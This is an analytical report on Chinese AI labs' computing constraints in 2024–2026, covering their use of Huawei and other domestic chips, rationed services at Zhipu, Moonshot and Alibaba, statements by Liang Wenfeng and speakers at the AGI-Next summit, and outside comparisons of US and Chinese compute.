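### How the labs used Chinese chips

Zhipu turned to Chinese chips for inference. Reuters reported on 31 March 2026 that the company was speeding up its use of them to meet a sharp rise in demand for its models since February. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the GLM models ran as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading foreign ones.

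According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu achieved this with custom kernels that combine several operations, and with software that hides memory and communication delays. The announcement does not give speeds or name the foreign chips. Huawei's results make the claim plausible, but it comes from a company with an interest in making Chinese chips look good.

ByteDance was using Nvidia chips and exploring Chinese ones. In June 2026 Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, found a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to speed up its main inference software with CUDA. Another, which mentioned both training and inference, gave priority to applicants with experience of Ascend or of chips from Cambricon, a Chinese designer. The second advertisement shows that ByteDance wanted these skills, but not how many Chinese chips it had or what it used them for. Baidu and Alibaba also design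 their own AI chips, with Baidu's sold under the name Kunlun.

DeepSeek went further with Huawei's chips in 2026. In December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had published the software it uses for inference on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is stronger evidence of use than a job advertisement or laboratory test, though it doesn't show what share of DeepSeek's traffic ran on Nvidia chips.

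According to leaked, unconfirmed minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in July, DeepSeek was allotted 16,000 Ascend 950s. If the figure is right, DeepSeek was due to receive nearly eight times as many chips as it had used to train V3, though not necessarily eight times as much compute, because the two kinds of chip differ.

DeepSeek also reportedly used Ascend chips for post-training V4. Post-training is a natural next step after inference because much of it can consist of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the developer adjusts the model based on their scores. Zhipu's training software, Slime, separates generating answers from adjusting the model. With such a design, a lab could in principle generate answers on Chinese chips and adjust the model on Nvidia ones.

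The evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips is much weaker. The clearest example among these labs is GLM-Image, an image-generation model that Zhipu released in early 2026 and says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues estimate that Zhipu's largest models have 10 to 100 times as many. Stored as 16-bit numbers, GLM-Image's parameters take up 32 gigabytes, while a trillion parameters would take up 2,000. A model that large needs many more chips, which puts more strain on the links between them and makes failures more likely.

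Wu and colleagues' "best guess" was that Chinese labs used domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. This estimate is based partly on job advertisements, but it fits what the companies have reported. Zhipu's claims about GLM-5 in its 2025 results, Huawei's measurements and DeepSeek's statement about live traffic all concern inference.

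## How short of compute the labs were, by their leaders' accounts and by outside measures

Chinese chips gave the labs another source of compute, but in 2026 several labs still could not serve everyone who wanted their models, and some turned away paying customers. Some lab leaders said they had far less compute than American companies. The available outside estimates suggest that American companies had roughly ten times as much or more, though each estimate covers only part of the industry.

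### Rationed services

Alibaba was early to blame the chip rules in public. In November 2023, a month after the United States restricted the A800 and H800, it abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business, saying that export controls "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. Alibaba was explaining the decision to investors, so it had a reason to point to a cause outside its control.

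By June 2024 the shortage was affecting users. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. According to that report, Moonshot was warning chatbot users that computing power might run short at peak hours, while Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling corporate customers with heavy needs to wait in line. The video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video generator. ByteDance declined to comment on "market rumors", and the other companies did not respond.

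In January 2026 Zhipu said it would cut new sign-ups for its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, to 20 per cent of existing levels, according to *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*. The company said rapid growth in users after it released GLM-4.7 had temporarily strained its compute.

The strain lasted longer than Zhipu had suggested. After it released GLM-5 in February, users faced queues, delays and stuttering responses. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reports that the company was looking for outside suppliers of compute, despite having already expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times.

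By April the problem extended well beyond Zhipu. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that major developers and cloud companies were slowing their services, limiting access and raising prices. Coding assistants had increased demand sharply while chip supply remained tight. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its cheapest coding plan to new customers on 20 March and ended renewals on 13 April. Zhipu stopped automatically renewing an old plan that had no weekly limit and offered subscribers compensation. It said it wanted to improve the product and simplify its plans. The parts of the notice quoted in 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026), a Chinese news report, don't mention chips.

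Moonshot went further in July, suspending new consumer subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because requests over the previous 48 hours had brought it close to capacity. It promised to reserve "all available computing resources" for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). The shortage was probably real, since Moonshot was giving up revenue when interest in K3 was highest, although such an announcement also advertises a model's popularity.

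Zhipu reopened its coding plan on 31 July after adding capacity. *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026) reports that the company had also put in place a data-centre project of about one gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips. Before listing its shares, Zhipu had planned no AI data centre of its own. The gigawatt figure refers to electric power, and the compute it supports depends on how efficient the chips are.

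Rationing shows that demand exceeded capacity at the prices the labs charged, but not how much of the shortage came from US export controls, because demand was growing so fast. According to company figures in a September article, 华尔街见闻's *智谱悄悄上架天猫*, Zhipu's customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of 2026. Over the same period, Zhipu's cost per token fell by 80 per cent. If costs roughly follow compute, the company still needed about eight times as much compute for inference (40 × 0.2 = 8). Even a company free to buy any chip would have struggled to expand its capacity that quickly.

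The export controls made it harder for Chinese companies to catch up with demand for compute. Zhao Lidong, who founded the Chinese chip designer Enflame, said in January 2026 that compute was short worldwide but especially in China. Zhao sells chips to Chinese companies and so benefits if people believe this, but his claim fits the labs' difficulty in buying Nvidia's products.

### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

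DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described chips as the company's main constraint well before its models became famous. In July 2024 Yu Lili interviewed him for Waves, a brand of the Chinese business news site 36Kr, and asked about plans to raise money. Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

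Liang was not looking for outside investors at the time, which makes the statement more credible. DeepSeek also had High-Flyer's money and its cluster of A100s. A start-up that had to rent every chip might well have named money as its main problem.

In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the international leaders because their model designs and training techniques were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. In total, they needed four times as much compute for the same result. The labs could have compensated with more chips, but they needed better research to remove the inefficiency.

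In 2024 Liang treated chips as DeepSeek's most pressing constraint, but he did not think they explained everything. He also said that Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. He considered the real gap with the United States to be the difference between originality and imitation.

### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The speakers included senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Li Guangmi, who moderated a panel discussion, asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

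Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called this a "dangerous question" and put the probability at 20 per cent, which he considered very optimistic. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the discussion, gives 20 per cent; Bloomberg reported less than 20 per cent.

Lin's main reason was compute. He said the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much. He also thought OpenAI and other American companies used a huge amount of their compute for research on next-generation models. At Qwen, serving customers and meeting other delivery commitments took up "the vast majority of our compute".

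This division can make the gap in research compute much larger than the gap in total compute. If an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese lab and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese lab uses a tenth, the American lab has 50 times as much compute for research. These shares are illustrative, since Lin gave no exact figures.

Lin also said that Qwen's resources were too limited to run every pre-training experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the team used one with 1.8 billion. It later released the small model, partly because university students had even less compute. Testing ideas on a small model can rule out bad ones with little compute, but some problems appear only at a larger scale, as Moonshot found when it trained with Muon.

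Lin thought a shortage of chips might have one advantage, because it forces a company to design its algorithms and computing systems together, which companies with plenty of chips have little reason to do. He regretted missing an earlier chance to extend this approach to the chips themselves. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers had asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip. He and the designers had struggled to understand each other, and he wished he had pushed them harder.

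Lin's statement about Qwen's own compute is fairly strong evidence. Alibaba sells Qwen models through its cloud business, so it had little to gain from his pessimism, and he noted that speakers at such events were not supposed to be negative about everything. His estimate for the United States is weaker evidence, because he could not see how OpenAI used its chips.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. Because Chinese labs publish many of their models while the leading American labs keep most of theirs closed, he thought success among open models could make Chinese developers overconfident. He also questioned whether adding ever more data and compute was worth the cost, and expected the next advances to come from getting more intelligence out of each unit of investment.

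Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was the most optimistic of the AI developers on the panel. He rated China's chances of leading as "quite high". He said that if compute became the main bottleneck, China would need to overcome its limits in software and in chip production, especially lithography. But he put more weight on researchers' willingness to take risks. In his view, Chinese teams could quickly reproduce and improve a proven method, but too few were trying ideas that might fail.

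Yao attributed this caution to culture and the economic and business environment. Lin's account suggests another cause, which is that a lab that needs most of its chips for customers has fewer to spare for experiments that may produce nothing. Yao may also have felt the shortage less, since Omdia estimated that Tencent was one of the two largest Chinese buyers of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024.

The event also served the industry's interests. Zhipu had just listed its shares, and Tang suggested that the government could help create better conditions for innovation. Li Guangmi ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. Statements about a shortage support such requests, whether or not the speakers intend them to.

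### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

By 2026 Liang was raising money for DeepSeek, whose first outside funding round brought in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. In May he spoke to investors online for almost four hours. The minutes that leaked in July came from this meeting and spread through WeChat groups as a supposed transcript.

The business news site Huxiu published the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) with a warning that names and numbers might be wrong, because speech-recognition software had produced the transcript and an AI system had tidied it without separating the speakers. Huxiu had not checked the original recording. 李 and 温 reported in the newspaper *National Business Daily* (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, 2026) that institutional investors in DeepSeek vouched for the content, but Liang has not confirmed it.

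In the leaked text, Liang attributes all the visible differences between China and the United States, including those in talent and applications, to computing resources. This is a much broader claim than he made in 2024. He reasons that researchers with less compute run fewer experiments, gain less experience and therefore appear less talented.

DeepSeek considered itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

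The one-twentieth figure seems hard to reconcile with Liang's 2024 estimate that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the leaders. DeepSeek had become more efficient, but the lag probably explains part of the difference. Reaching a given level of capability a year later takes less compute, because methods have improved and other companies have shown what works. It is also unclear whether the comparison covers single training runs or all the compute each company owns.

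Liang reportedly said that the world's largest model had about 800 billion active parameters, while the largest Chinese ones had tens of billions. The 800 billion figure is uncertain, since the leading American labs generally do not publish the sizes of their models. Training a model of that size would take about 22 times as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on the same amount of text. Liang estimated that it would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascend 950s would be 8 per cent of the number needed.

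Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang described a constraint other than compute. In selected answers translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, he said the main gap in post-training was high-quality data labelling, in which people write or check examples for a model to learn from. He said progress depended on time rather than money or chips, because Chinese labs had begun this work seriously only about six months earlier. He expected them to largely solve the problem within a year.

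Elsewhere in the same session, Liang says that data labelling is too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital, and that half of its core researchers are working on labelling. In both answers the obstacle is something other than a lack of chips, and both could be true if money limits how much labelling DeepSeek can buy while training suitable people limits how fast it can expand.

Liang also says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. This conflicts with Lin's account, though the two may be describing different stages of research. One researcher can test a new idea on a small model, but testing whether it works on a large one takes far more compute. Liang expected customer demand, not compute, to eventually limit sales to businesses, but Zhipu and Moonshot were turning customers away within two months of the meeting.

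He also thought China had too many companies building large models, which spread its resources thinly. By his count, the United States had about three serious competitors. Spreading resources this way, which export controls did not cause, could leave each Chinese lab short of compute even if the country's total grew.

Liang had reasons to stress compute when speaking to investors. Attributing DeepSeek's lag to a shortage of chips suggests that its researchers are as good as anyone's and that new money can help it catch up. The one-twentieth figure also makes the company look exceptionally efficient. But he told the same investors that their 50 billion yuan would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American one. He was also speaking in private, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the leak frustrated him,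 so he probably did not intend these remarks as a public appeal.

### Outside measures

Figures from outside the labs, or calculated from published details of their models, allow a rough check on these statements:

| Comparison | Year | US figure as a multiple of the Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 11 to 12 |
| Raw computing power of the Nvidia Hopper chips that Microsoft and ByteDance bought | 2024 | Up to about 14 |
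| Capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger data centre | 2026 | About 14 |

All three are near the lower end of Lin's range, but the close agreement is partly a coincidence. The training figures cover only one pair of models, with very different designs, and don't show how many chips each company had for other work.

The comparison of chip purchases uses Omdia's estimates. It assumes that Microsoft bought only full-strength chips and ByteDance bought only H20s, which gives the largest possible gap. The figures cover one year and leave out chips from other makers and chips that ByteDance rented abroad.

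Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the overall gap between China and the United States could be larger or smaller.

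Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had vary more. In late 2024 ChinaTalk cited a guess by Dylan Patel, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. The leaked transcript implies that in March 2026 it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H-series chips. The 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek has described publicly would together have about the arithmetic speed of 5,000 H100s, which fits the transcript better. But Patel's guess could also fit if most of the chips were H20s, because 50,000 H20s have only about the arithmetic speed of 7,000 H100s.

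Chinese suppliers' growing share of the domestic AI chip market is a less useful guide to the shortage, because it could rise simply through Nvidia selling less in China, even if the labs have no more compute than before. 崔's *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers met about 34 per cent of the country's demand for AI GPUs in 2024, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. The bank expected 82 per cent by 2027.

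In November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". China has been a large market for Nvidia, and Huang has long opposed rules that limit its sales there. The case for restricting Nvidia's best chips is weaker if Chinese companies can keep up without them. Huang was also talking about AI as a whole, not just compute, and the strength of Chinese models gives him some support. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay fairly close to them if it uses efficient methods and follows approaches others have proved, but it will still have less capacity to serve users and test its own ideas.
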